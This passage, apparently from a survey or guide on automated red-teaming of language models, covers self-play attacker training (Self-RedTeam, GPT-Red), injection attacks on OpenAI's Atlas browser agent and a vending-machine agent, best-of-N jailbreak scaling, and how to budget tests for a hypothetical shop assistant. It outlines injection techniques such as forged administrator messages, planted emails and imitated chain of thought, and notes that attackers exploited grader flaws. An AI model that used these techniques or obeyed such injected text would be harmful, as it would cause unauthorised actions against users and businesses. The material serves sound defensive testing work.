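They then added a reward for differing from a set of attacks that the untrained model had written. In one run, the extra reward slightly lowered success on familiar goals but raised both variety and success on unseen ones. In another, which used the settings that had worked best without the extra reward, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded even on familiar goals. They ran each version only once. They also gave the two rewards equal weight, and a smaller variety reward might have avoided the collapse. They could not identify any new features in the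 attacks from the successful run, which suggests that the better score did not reflect new ideas.

Tava measured how attacks lost variety during training. The attacker, based on Qwen2.5-14B, earned a reward only for success, and the defender was learning at the same time. In three runs, the share of 26 test goals on which the attacker's first attack succeeded rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. Meanwhile, the average embedding distance between attacks on the same goal fell by 37% to 39%. Longer attacks explain part of this decline, but the distance still fell by 28% to 32% among attacks of similar length.

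The share of successful attacks framed as fiction or hypotheticals also rose, from 14% early in training to 63% at the end. A filter for near-duplicates would have missed most of this change, because most of the final attacks were not close copies of one another. In two of the runs, variety rose at first, so a tester who checked only the early rounds would have seen no problem.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim et al., 2026) reports a similar collapse with the same family of training algorithms, and two recently proposed remedies did not fix it.

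A search that enforces variety with fixed limits can do better. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, required their attack set to be varied and to cover six threat categories. With both requirements, the search found 47 vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B across all six categories. Without the variety requirement, it found 39 in four categories, and its diversity score fell from 0.81 to 0.42. Without the coverage requirement, it found 44, nearly as many as with both requirements, but in only two categories.

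*ASPIRE* uses one component to look for new weaknesses and another to develop promising ones. The exploring component alone found 81 distinct combinations with a 40.0% success rate, and the developing component alone found 24 with a 45.5% success rate. Together they found 96 with a 52.4% success rate, so variety and success don't always conflict. A tester who compared the two components by success rate alone would have chosen the developing one, which found far fewer combinations.

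A somewhat lower success rate is also worth accepting for more variety. Once the shop knows that its assistant believes false claims of approval, the 821st success of that kind is less useful than a failed attempt on a rule that nobody has tested. After comparing many attacks, *OpenRT* similarly recommends varied methods for discovering weaknesses and narrow ones for exploiting those already known. In its tests on GPT-5.2, one attack with little variety succeeded 97.5% of the time, compared with 11.0% for a much more varied one.

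### Why a full taxonomy can miss a deployment's risks

A search could fill all 100 cells of Rainbow Teaming's grid, or find failures in all 314 of AutoRedTeamer's risk categories, without ever asking the shop for a late refund. General taxonomies also weight every category equally, although the shop could lose far more from one flaw in how it handles refunds than from dozens of offensive jokes.

The shop can keep the method and change the axes. One axis could list its rules, such as those on refunds, discounts and other customers' data, and the other could list the places where an attacker can put text, such as the chat, the returns form and product descriptions. *ASPIRE* automates part of this by working out from an agent's tools where untrusted content can enter and which actions could do damage. Someone still has to supply the rules, because a list of tools would include the refund function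 but not necessarily the 30-day limit.

Even a well-chosen cell can contain several flaws. The false approval claim and the corrected delivery date both belong under "late refund, by chat", but an archive with one prompt per cell would keep only one of them. *RainbowPlus* (2025), a later version of the method, stores every prompt that passes a quality threshold, which makes a second flaw easier to notice.

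An experiment by Samvelyan and colleagues shows that a filled grid can leave many attacks undiscovered. After they trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse the prompts from 12 archives, only 0.3% of the prompts from three other archives succeeded. But when they ran the search again on the trained model, the search filled the same 100 cells with new prompts, 39% of which succeeded.

Empty cells need just as much care to interpret, because the attacker may have tried a cell 500 times without success or never tried it. The tester should record the number of attempts in each cell and how close the best one came to succeeding.

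## Training an attacker against defenders that also learn

Training a model to refuse a stored set of attacks mainly protects it against that set, as the Rainbow Teaming experiment showed. *GPT-Red* explains that such sets are too small for this training, so a model can learn their patterns and still be vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

If the shop trains its assistant on thousands of false claims that an employee approved a refund, the assistant may learn to distrust any message that mentions an employee. It would then pass a test on similar claims, but a customer who asks for a corrected delivery date would still get a refund.

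An attacker trained against one fixed defender learns that model's weaknesses and little else. In self-play, the attacker and defender learn at the same time, each from the other's behaviour. Once the defender learns to resist an attack, that attack stops earning reward and the attacker has to find another, which gives the defender something new to learn from.

### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a system that trains a single language model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a starting request to make it harder to handle safely, and the defender answers the rewritten request. Each role reasons privately before it writes, and a separate judge model scores the result.

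Some of the starting requests are harmful and others only look harmful, such as a request for a program that reads public government files. The defender earns reward for giving harmless replies, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so the attacker can also win by getting it to refuse a harmless request. Without the reward for answering harmless requests, a defender could win every round by refusing everything.

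The approach has a theoretical basis. Let J(*a*, L(*a*)) be the judge's score for an attack *a* and the defender's response, from −1 to 1, where a negative score means a harmful response and a plain refusal scores 0. The two sides play for

min over attackers, max over defenders: average of J(*a*, L(*a*))

A Nash equilibrium is a point at which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The average score there must be at least 0, because the defender could otherwise do better by refusing everything. No single attack can score below that average, because the attacker would switch to it. Every attack therefore scores at least 0, so the defender answers all of them safely.

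However, the guarantee counts a response as safe if the judge accepts it, so it does not cover harms that the judge misses. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

Self-RedTeam was tested on five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Its attacks were 17.8% more varied in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. That attacker increasingly wrote about disinformation and social media campaigns, whatever request it started from. Self-play cut attack success rates by up to 95% on models that had already undergone safety training.

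Self-play does not always keep attacks varied, though. In Tava's experiment, the attacks lost over a third of their variety even though the defender was also learning. Both results can be true, since self-play may slow this loss without stopping it.

The two sides also have to stay fairly evenly matched, because the attacker has few successes to learn from if the defender improves too quickly. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore trained their attacker on a planned sequence of tasks before letting both sides learn together. *CoDeL* (2026) applies a similar idea to indirect prompt injection. Its attacker searches for new injections by altering and combining earlier ones, and its defender trains on both attacked and clean tasks.

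### An attacker for the Atlas browser

Before it announced GPT-Red, OpenAI trained an attacker for the agent in its Atlas browser. The agent reads web pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the attacker to write indirect prompt injections.

Before submitting an attack, the attacker could send a draft to a simulator, which ran the browser agent on it and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then used this record to revise the draft. OpenAI does not show the agent's full reasoning to outside users, so its attacker had an advantage over real ones.

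In one example, the attacker placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI reports that the attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks that took tens or even hundreds of steps. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

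OpenAI then trained new versions of the agent on the attacks that still worked, and released one to all Atlas users. It also used the attack records to improve monitoring and the agent's safety instructions. OpenAI repeats this cycle of attack and repair, whereas self-play trains both sides in the same run. OpenAI published an example but no success rates, so it is hard to tell how much safer the browser became. The company says prompt injection, like online scams, will probably never be fully solved.

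### GPT-Red's training cycle

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, uses self-play on a far larger scale. It started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained against a pool of defenders. Each training cycle has seven steps:

1. The software picks a task environment, made up of a conversation, a set of files and one defender from the pool.
2. It chooses a goal for the attacker, such as deleting a directory or sending a secret key to a web address. It also chooses where the attack will go, usually in a tool response, which is the text an agent receives after it runs a search, opens an email or calls another program. The attacker gets some background, such as the user's latest message.
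3. The attacker writes drafts, tries them on the defender and submits a final version. The software discards the trial runs.
4. The software checks whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. The software inserts a valid attack and lets the defender continue its task from that point.
6. The software scores both sides.
7. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker and the defender.

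In indirect injection, the attacker earns its reward if the attack stays within its limits and achieves the goal. The defender has to ignore the malicious instruction and finish the user's task, so both sides can lose. For example, the shop's assistant might read a product description that tells it to lower a price. If the assistant leaves the price alone but never answers the customer's question, both sides lose. If the defender's reward left out the user's task, the defender could learn to ignore everything it reads.

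For direct injection, a program usually checks whether the defender broke a rule, and the rewards are often zero-sum. For jailbreaks, a judge uses a rubric to score how close the response comes to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker tries to raise this score and the defender tries to lower it.

OpenAI used about as much compute to train GPT-Red as it used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models, and calls the effort the largest documented safety training run. Part of the training used ordinary tasks so that the attacker would stay good at following instructions.

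### Ordinary tasks as attack environments

Training on this scale needs far more scenarios than people could write, so OpenAI converts tasks it already uses to teach its models ordinary skills. The software starts the task, interrupts it at a tool response, and lets the attacker edit a marked part of the text. For example, a task about summarising emails becomes an injection test if the attacker writes the body of one email.

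These environments cover web browsing, services such as Gmail and Google Calendar, programs that developers connect to the model, and coding projects. In some that use images, the attacker might change a banner advertisement in a screenshot or replace a retrieved document with a picture that still contains the facts needed for the user's task. In the direct injection environments, the attacker writes a message that conflicts with a higher-priority rule, such as never revealing a PIN.

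New training tasks can become new attack environments, so red-teaming can expand as the model's abilities grow. The defenders also train to resist attacks while doing the kinds of work they will do for users.

### Limits on what the attacker may change

GPT-Red can change only one tool response or a small number of files with no special authority, so that its attacks stay realistic. For example, it can rewrite a web page that the defender finds, but not the search tool or the user's file of standing instructions. Some environments also limit the attack's length or require it to match the tool's usual data format.

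Programs and language models check these limits. The jailbreak environments have two more filters. One rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for something like a translation, since the answer would give the user nothing new. The other rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

The researchers reviewed the validity checks qualitatively and judged them highly effective. But *GPT-Red* also describes attacks that exploited the scoring. In one, the rule banned emojis, symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The automatic grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation, although few people would call that a safety failure. The paper reports that its attackers often used such ambiguous prompts, so some of their successes in training were grading errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that later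 tests of direct injection used improved grading that removes ambiguity and is harder to exploit.

The attacker also has more information than most real attackers. It can query the defender while it works, and it sometimes sees the defender's whole run, often with the probabilities the defender gave to each token. A customer of the shop would see only the replies. GPT-Red's success rates therefore better estimate what a well-informed attacker could do than what an ordinary customer could.

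### Why one defender was not enough

When OpenAI trained the attacker against a single defender in preliminary experiments, the attacker often converged on a narrow class of attacks. Suppose one trick works on that defender 90% of the time. Repeating it earns an average reward of 0.9, so the attacker gains little by looking for others.

Suppose there are three defenders, and the trick works on only one of them. Repeating it earns an average of 0.3. An attacker that identifies which defender it is facing and then picks a suitable trick could still earn 0.9. The researchers wanted roughly this from a varied pool, especially one whose members resist different attacks.

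To test the idea, they trained an early attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks found against each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which is decent evidence that the attacker had learned to adapt to particular models. The test does not measure how many different weaknesses the attacker found. Because the defenders were fixed, it also shows only the benefit of having several defenders, not of letting them learn.

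OpenAI studied the effect of learning in smaller experiments on direct injection. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy, fell as the defender learned to resist that strategy, and then rose again. The attacker first made simple attempts to override the instructions and later made more complex ones, such as imitating the defender's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) so that the defender would treat the text as its own. Later versions of the attacker did better against almost every version of the defender, old or new, so they had not merely learned to beat their latest opponent.

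Defenders trained against a learning attacker came to resist a larger share of attacks than those trained against fixed attackers, and they improved faster. When only the attacker learned, it did well against the defender it trained against but worse against others, and it was more likely to repeat itself.

### What GPT-Red achieved

The main results use different denominators, so a reader can't compare them directly:

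| Test | Result | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Live vending-machine agent | All 3 goals achieved | 3 goals on one system |
| Data theft from a coding agent | More successes than untrained GPT-5.5 | 10 scenarios, with three runs per attacker |
| Indirect injection of GPT-5.6, held-out exercise | Below 4% succeeded | All queries to the defender |
| Direct injection of GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% succeeded | All attempts in held-out environments |
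| GPT-5.6 on held-out attacks, datasets and domains | Just over 50% to 89% resisted | Attacks in each held-out set |

"Held-out" means that the developers kept the material out of training.

The vending-machine test is the closest to a real business. An agent called Vendy, made by Andon Labs, runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation that closely matched it. After testing many messages in the simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The attack used false details to make a message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

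The shop worries about these kinds of failure, and each goal was a specific change that a tester could check. But this was one system, and few outside attackers would have such an accurate copy to practise on. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and says new safeguards are in testing.

In the data-theft test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each attacked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and was then trained further, so the comparison is a fair test of what the extra training added. Both attackers could choose which of the ten scenarios to try next and apply lessons from one to another. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

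OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. For the held-out exercise on indirect injection, it took scenarios from the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new model, to under 4% on GPT-5.6. Of that model's three versions, Sol, the flagship and most capable, was slightly the easiest to attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the cheapest.

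Each rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of queries to the defender, which is a poor measure of the chance of a breach in a real product. OpenAI ran the exercise without the safeguards around the model, which makes the rate higher than a real attacker would achieve. But the attacker controlled only one message and the rate is for single attempts, which could make it lower. GPT-Red broke the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, more than human testers did. Comparing that figure with 3.77% of queries would exaggerate the improvement, because one counts scenarios and the other counts queries.

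*GPT-Red* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of direct injection attempts. This average can hide types of attack that succeed more often. On a separate set of attacks that imitate the defender's reasoning, robustness rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. The remaining 4.1% failure rate is still about 80 times the average for direct injection.

The figures of just over 50% to 89% come from tests that OpenAI deliberately made difficult. It ranked some of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each broad type of task and excluded all agentic coding from the injection training. Attacks succeeded between 11% and almost 50% of the time, although labeling and scoring mistakes may account for some of that. The training clearly helped with attacks and tasks the model had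 not seen, but much less than the 0.05% figure might suggest.

GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack people wrote for the competition, although the grader wrongly counted one as a success. This is weaker evidence because the attacks were fixed and targeted older models.

OpenAI says the training did not reduce GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests.

### Gaps in the training and testing

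GPT-Red was trained less on images, multi-turn attacks and content-policy jailbreaks than on text injections. This gap seems to have affected GPT-5.6, whose system card reports that Sol was about as robust to multi-turn jailbreaks as GPT-5.5, despite the large gains on injections. OpenAI calls the jailbreak results directional because it was still changing the test, but they are a good reason not to treat resistance to injection as general safety.

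Most of the low success rates are for attacks by GPT-Red, which also supplied the training data. New environments make the test harder, but GPT-5.6 may still have learned to recognise patterns in GPT-Red's attacks. Testing with a different attacker would provide a better check.

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, which is a sensible precaution with a model trained to cause harm. As a result, outsiders cannot repeat the tests, and the shop cannot run GPT-Red against its own assistant, only buy a model that GPT-Red helped to train.

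How much that helps depends on how closely the shop resembles OpenAI's environments, which came largely from tasks for training general-purpose models and had attack goals such as stealing data, running untrusted code and deleting files. A model trained in them may learn to ignore an instruction hidden in a product description, but it is less likely to learn that a refund on day 45 needs staff approval or that a customer should not be able to change a delivery date. A customer who lies about the date may not give the assistant any instruction it could recognise as an attack.

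The shop could still borrow the method by converting its own recorded tasks into attack environments, with the same limits and payment check as its refund test. This would produce tests that match its business, even if it didn't train an attacker.

### GPT-6 and later evidence

OpenAI continued the same approach with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes both an internal test with GPT-Red and an outside test by Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions. Both covered indirect injection:

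| Test | What the rate measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | Successes per query to the defender | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan, 1,810 selected attacks | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged over attack goals | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The internal rate fell about 18-fold and the outside rate about threefold. The different denominators explain only a little of this gap. If all attempts were independent, the internal rates would imply about a 44% chance of success within 15 attempts for Sol and 3% for Astra, which is still a 14-fold drop. One likely reason for the gap is that a model improves most against the kind of attacker that trained it. Gray Swan also selected the attacks for its benchmark, and they may be harder than GPT-Red's average attempt. Either way, the outside result is the safer guide for a business, and it still shows a substantial improvement.

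For jailbreaks, OpenAI addressed the problem of a familiar attacker more directly. Half of the prompts in its fixed test came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and Astra refused a high share of all the prompts. Astra also did better than earlier models against multi-turn attackers that OpenAI describes as quite different from those used in training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company ran new rounds of tests with its latest internal attackers.

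Models in the GPT-6 family differ in how well they resist prompt injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones. If Astra was given the same test, indirect attacks succeed about 14 times as often on GPT-6 Sol as on Astra. The two models have the same direct injection score, so a business choosing between them could not detect this difference from that score alone.

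Liu and colleagues name two related 2025 systems from other groups, AdvGame and WaltzRL. Several AdvGame researchers have worked at Meta. *GPT-Red* also cites work on defending Google's Gemini against indirect injection, but classes it among earlier projects whose attackers were untrained or trained on narrow goals.

Some informal evidence also comes from a challenge described by the software developer Simon Willison, in which people tried to make an email agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reveal a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. If they were independent and of typical quality, the true success rate would probably be below about 0.05%. But they all targeted one secret in one set-up, with written rules against this kind of attack, and nobody had trained an attacker for the task.

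Willison concludes that the labs' training has made injections much harder, but advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage. TechRepublic recommends that the application's own code check every tool call against what the user is allowed to do, and that a person approve any payment. In the shop, a refund tool that checks the approval log would block an unapproved late refund even if the attacker had got the assistant to request it.

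## Choosing how many attempts to make and how strong an attacker to use

A test of ten attempts will usually miss an attack that works once in 100 attempts, but a few hundred fraudsters would find it. A tester therefore has to decide how many attempts to make at each goal. The tester also has to choose how strong an attacker to use, because a weak one may fail a thousand times at a goal that a stronger one would achieve within five attempts. More attempts and stronger attackers both cost money, so the tester has to trade one against the other.

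### The chance of at least one success

Let p be the chance that a single attempt at a goal succeeds. The attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When p is 1%, ten attempts have about a 10% chance of at least one success, 100 have a 63% chance, and 300 have a 95% chance.

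The formula applies to one goal at a time, and an average over goals can hide a lot. The table compares two sets of goals with the same success rate on the first attempt:

| Attempts per goal | Goals broken if all have p = 0.01 | Goals broken if half have p = 0.02 and half p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 50% |

A tester who knew only the 1% average could not tell these cases apart, even though half the goals in one of them are safe from this attack however long it runs, so it is worth recording successes for each goal separately. When comparing methods, each must also get the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that gave one method 392 attempts and the other one.

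A tester who has stored the results of many attempts can work out what a smaller test would have found. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) does this by counting the possible subsets. If 4 of 200 stored attempts succeeded, a random 50 of them would include at least one success 69% of the time. The first success would come on average at attempt (200 + 1) ÷ (4 + 1), or about the 40th.

These calculations assume that the attempts differ. If the attacker sends the same text to a target that always gives the same answer, 100 attempts are no more useful than one. To check for this, *Depth, Not Breadth* recommends dividing the number of distinct responses to each goal by the number of attempts. A result near 1 means that almost every attempt drew a new response.

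### Why success keeps growing slowly

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured how success grows over thousands of attempts. The attack repeats a harmful request with random changes to its capitalization, letter order and characters. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it succeeded on 41% of 159 HarmBench requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. Unaltered requests sent once succeeded 0.6% of the time. Luck played a large part, since successful prompts worked only about 20% of the time when resent.

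For many models, the results roughly followed a power law:

−ln(share of goals broken within N attempts) = a × N^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to forecast the share of goals broken after 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. Their forecasts were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break.

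*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) traces this slow growth to differences in how hard goals are to break. The chance that a single goal survives falls exponentially with the number of attempts, much faster than a power law, but the average across goals of varying difficulty falls more slowly. Suppose four goals have success chances of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% per attempt. Ten attempts at each would break 19% of them on average, 100 would break 43%, 1,000 would break 68% and 10,000 would break 91%. The easiest goals break early, and each tenfold increase in attempts mainly breaks the next-hardest one.

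Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law with exponent b appears when the density of goals near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), and, under mild conditions, only then. This also explains why attacks on Llama 3 8B were an exception, with a success rate that rose faster than a power law. The attack broke every request within the allowed attempts, so there was no group of very hard goals with p near 0.

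Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this idea into a forecasting tool. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, and estimate its shape from n attempts at each goal. One parameter of the curve, α, then sets how fast the share of unbroken goals shrinks:

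share unbroken after N attempts ≈ share unbroken after n attempts × (n ÷ N)^α

Predictions of the success rate at 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per goal, had an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Putting each goal's observed success rate into the basic formula gave an error of 12.04 points, largely because this method predicts that a goal with no success in the first 100 attempts will never have one.

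If the shop breaks 60% of its goals in 100 attempts each and estimates α at 0.4, it should expect to break about 84% in 1,000 attempts each. By the same formula, reaching 95% would take about 18,000 attempts per goal, which may be reason enough to try a different attacker.

The best attack can also depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse on the first attempt than an attacker trained to write adversarial suffixes, but overtook it by the 15th. Feng and colleagues found that after 1,000 attempts, the text changes had succeeded on 93% of goals and the trained attacker on 75%.

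Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law itself. He found that the exponent drifts upwards as N grows, so a fixed power law fitted to a small test would tend to underestimate success in a large one. That would fit the low forecasts for easily broken models. Earlier researchers had also reported that the power law eventually gives way to exponential growth. Biroli suggests that this happens because a benchmark has a limited number of goals, so eventually only the few hardest are left. He tested only five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the experiments added noise to the models' internal representation of the prompt, which an outsider could not do.

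All these formulas assume that every goal has some chance of success, however small. Hughes and colleagues suggest that their attack may eventually succeed on any request. This is plausible for a model's written replies but not for actions blocked by ordinary code. If the shop's refund tool checks the approval log correctly, the chance of an unapproved late refund through that tool is zero, but a fitted curve would still predict an eventual breach.

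### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A test with 1,000 different messages may contain no failures even though one message in 100,000 would cause one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate such risks from the near misses:

1. Estimate each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. This requires either many responses per query or access to the probabilities the model gives to each token.
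2. Convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the size of the deployment. The score that one query in n should exceed is the ψ for which ln(1/n) = cψ + d, where c and d come from the fitted line.

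The main experiments measured how likely Claude models were to reveal information about 19 dangerous substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. A factor of ten is still a wide margin, because with a forecast of 0.1%, the true value could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%.

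Small risks also add up across a deployment. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each gets one response,

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each message to the shop's assistant has a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing an unauthorised discount, the chance of at least one such discount in 100,000 messages is about 86%.

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. That is reasonable for customers who find a flaw by accident, but less so for fraudsters, who revise messages that fail and copy one another's successful ones. The largest deployments in the experiments were only about a thousand times the size of the test, so a forecast for billions of queries would go well beyond this evidence.

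### Attempts that learn from earlier replies

The basic formula assumes that attempts are independent. But an attacker that reads the target's replies can become more likely to succeed over successive attempts, or less likely if it keeps pursuing a bad idea.

*GPT-Red* directly compares independent attempts with sequential ones. An OpenAI model with no red-team training tried to make a GPT-5-series model break a higher-priority instruction. It either made N independent attempts or queried the target N times in sequence, using the results to revise its attack. A test case counted as broken if at least one attempt succeeded. More queries helped in both conditions, but the sequential attacker broke more cases with the same number of queries, and its lead grew as that number rose.

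PAIR showed the opposite in 2023, when long chains of revisions did worse than fresh starts because the attacker repeated itself. The newer attacker was probably better at using a long history, and it could also edit its attack in a file, write code to generate variations and see the target's full run. However, the comparison holds only the number of queries constant, and an attacker that reads and reasons about every earlier result may use more computing time per query.

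For a tester with an attack library, an easier way to learn from earlier attempts is to keep the attacks fixed and change how often the software uses each one. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) tested bandit algorithms, which shift attempts towards the options that have worked so far while still trying others. With only the ten weakest jailbreaks in the collection available, three of these algorithms averaged a success rate of about 50% across 15 targets, compared with about 20% when the software didn't favour any jailbreak.

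### How success depends on ability

The capability gap is the difference in general ability between attacker and target. Panfilov and colleagues trained 22 open models not to refuse the attacker's role, then tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs covering 29 targets. The attackers used four methods, including PAIR and TAP, on the first 50 requests in HarmBench. An attack on a request counted as successful if any of up to 25 attempts worked, and the researchers kept the best method's result for each pair. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from physics to law.

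Average attack success rose almost linearly with the attacker's MMLU-Pro score. Scores in subjects such as psychology predicted success better than scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that persuasion matters more than technical knowledge, although the evidence is only a correlation.

For targets, the pattern was instead an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. Attack success fell gradually as target scores approached 0.62, the strongest attacker's score, and sharply beyond that point.

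To model this curve, the researchers used the logit, which converts a share x between 0 and 1 into a number on an unlimited scale:

logit(x) = ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(attack success rate) = k × gap + b

They fitted k and b separately for each target. The median line had k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. When the scores are equal, the gap is zero and the equation predicts success on about 31% of goals. A gap of +1 raises this to 72%, and a gap of −1 lowers it to 7%.

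Panfilov and colleagues then used the median line to forecast how human testers would fare, assuming that a person would score 0.898 on MMLU-Pro. For targets of increasing ability, the equation gives:

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted share of goals a human tester breaks |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 64% |
| 0.90 | 30% |
| 0.95 | 11% |
| 0.98 | 2% |

If this is right, people who rely on conversation alone will find fewer and fewer jailbreaks, and testers will need stronger models to do the attacking.

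The general pattern is well supported. A curve fitted to targets from the Qwen2.5 family closely predicted results for closed reasoning models that were not used in the fit. PAIR produced similar trends on ClearHarm, a second set of harmful requests, although it succeeded more often there. Individual predictions are less reliable, since the fits explained only about 60% of the variation in success on average.

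### Where the capability gap misleads

A model's exam score is a weak indicator of how much safety training it has had. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted, possibly because Llama 2 refused too readily and Llama 3 8B had been trained on attacks. Later Llama models followed the general trend. More recently, GPT-Red found Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, slightly easier to attack than the two cheaper versions, the opposite of what the capability gap predicts.

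The score is also a poor guide to how well a specially trained attacker will do. GPT-Red would probably get a similar exam result to GPT-5.5, the model it was trained from, so the equation would predict similar success. But *GPT-Red* reports that the trained model broke more scenarios than GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries to the defender. It also tended to use more queries when it could. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that training might produce such a jump, although they noted that trained attackers often transferred poorly to newer targets. GPT-Red, however, succeeded on unfamiliar systems too. These tests used prompt injections, so they don't show how far off the equation would be for requests for harmful information.

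The forecast for human testers is even less reliable. It treats people as having a fixed exam score, but they learn from one attempt to the next, share tricks and can use AI models themselves. Most of the targets in the study also scored well below 0.9, so the forecast extrapolates beyond most of the data. Small differences in score have large effects near the top of the scale. A rise from 0.95 to 0.98 cuts the predicted success rate from 11% to 2%, and a few faulty exam questions could account for part of that rise.

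For a business, the study's biggest limitation is that its attack goals were all requests for general harms. The airline tests suggest that breaking a refund rule may depend more on knowing the rule than on passing exams. The shop should therefore start with an attacker at least as capable as its assistant, give it the shop's rules, and run a small trial on the shop's own attack goals to decide whether a more expensive model is worth the money.

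### Setting a budget

The cost of an attempt includes more than the target's reply:

cost per attempt = attacker + target + automatic judge + resetting the test system

Published cost figures are often incomplete. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of a run with 100 attempts on GPT-4o at $9, not counting the time they spent reviewing every apparent success by hand. Panfilov and colleagues spent $2,000 on access to commercial models, but that figure leaves out the cost of running the attackers on their own hardware.

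A tester can save money by using a cheap judge to guide the attack and a better one to check all the attempts afterwards. When Panfilov and colleagues changed the guiding judge in PAIR, the change affected which prompt the attack ranked first but hardly affected whether any of the 25 attempts worked. This approach would not work if the attack stopped as soon as the cheap judge reported a success.

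The most useful figure for developers is the cost per distinct flaw:

cost per distinct flaw = (all attempts + human review) ÷ number of different flaws confirmed

Suppose the shop tries two attackers, and a person spends about a dollar's worth of time confirming and sorting each success:

| | Cheap attacker | Strong attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,000 | 200 |
| Cost of attempts, including automatic judging | $30 | $31 |
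| Successes | 120 | 40 |
| Cost of human review | $120 | $40 |
| Distinct flaws | 2 | 3 |
| Cost per success, before review | $0.25 | $0.78 |
| Cost per distinct flaw | $75 | $24 |

The cheap attacker costs a third as much as the expensive one per successful attack but three times as much per distinct flaw, because reviewers spend most of their time reading attacks that repeat the same flaws. Grouping similar successes before review would narrow the gap in cost per flaw.

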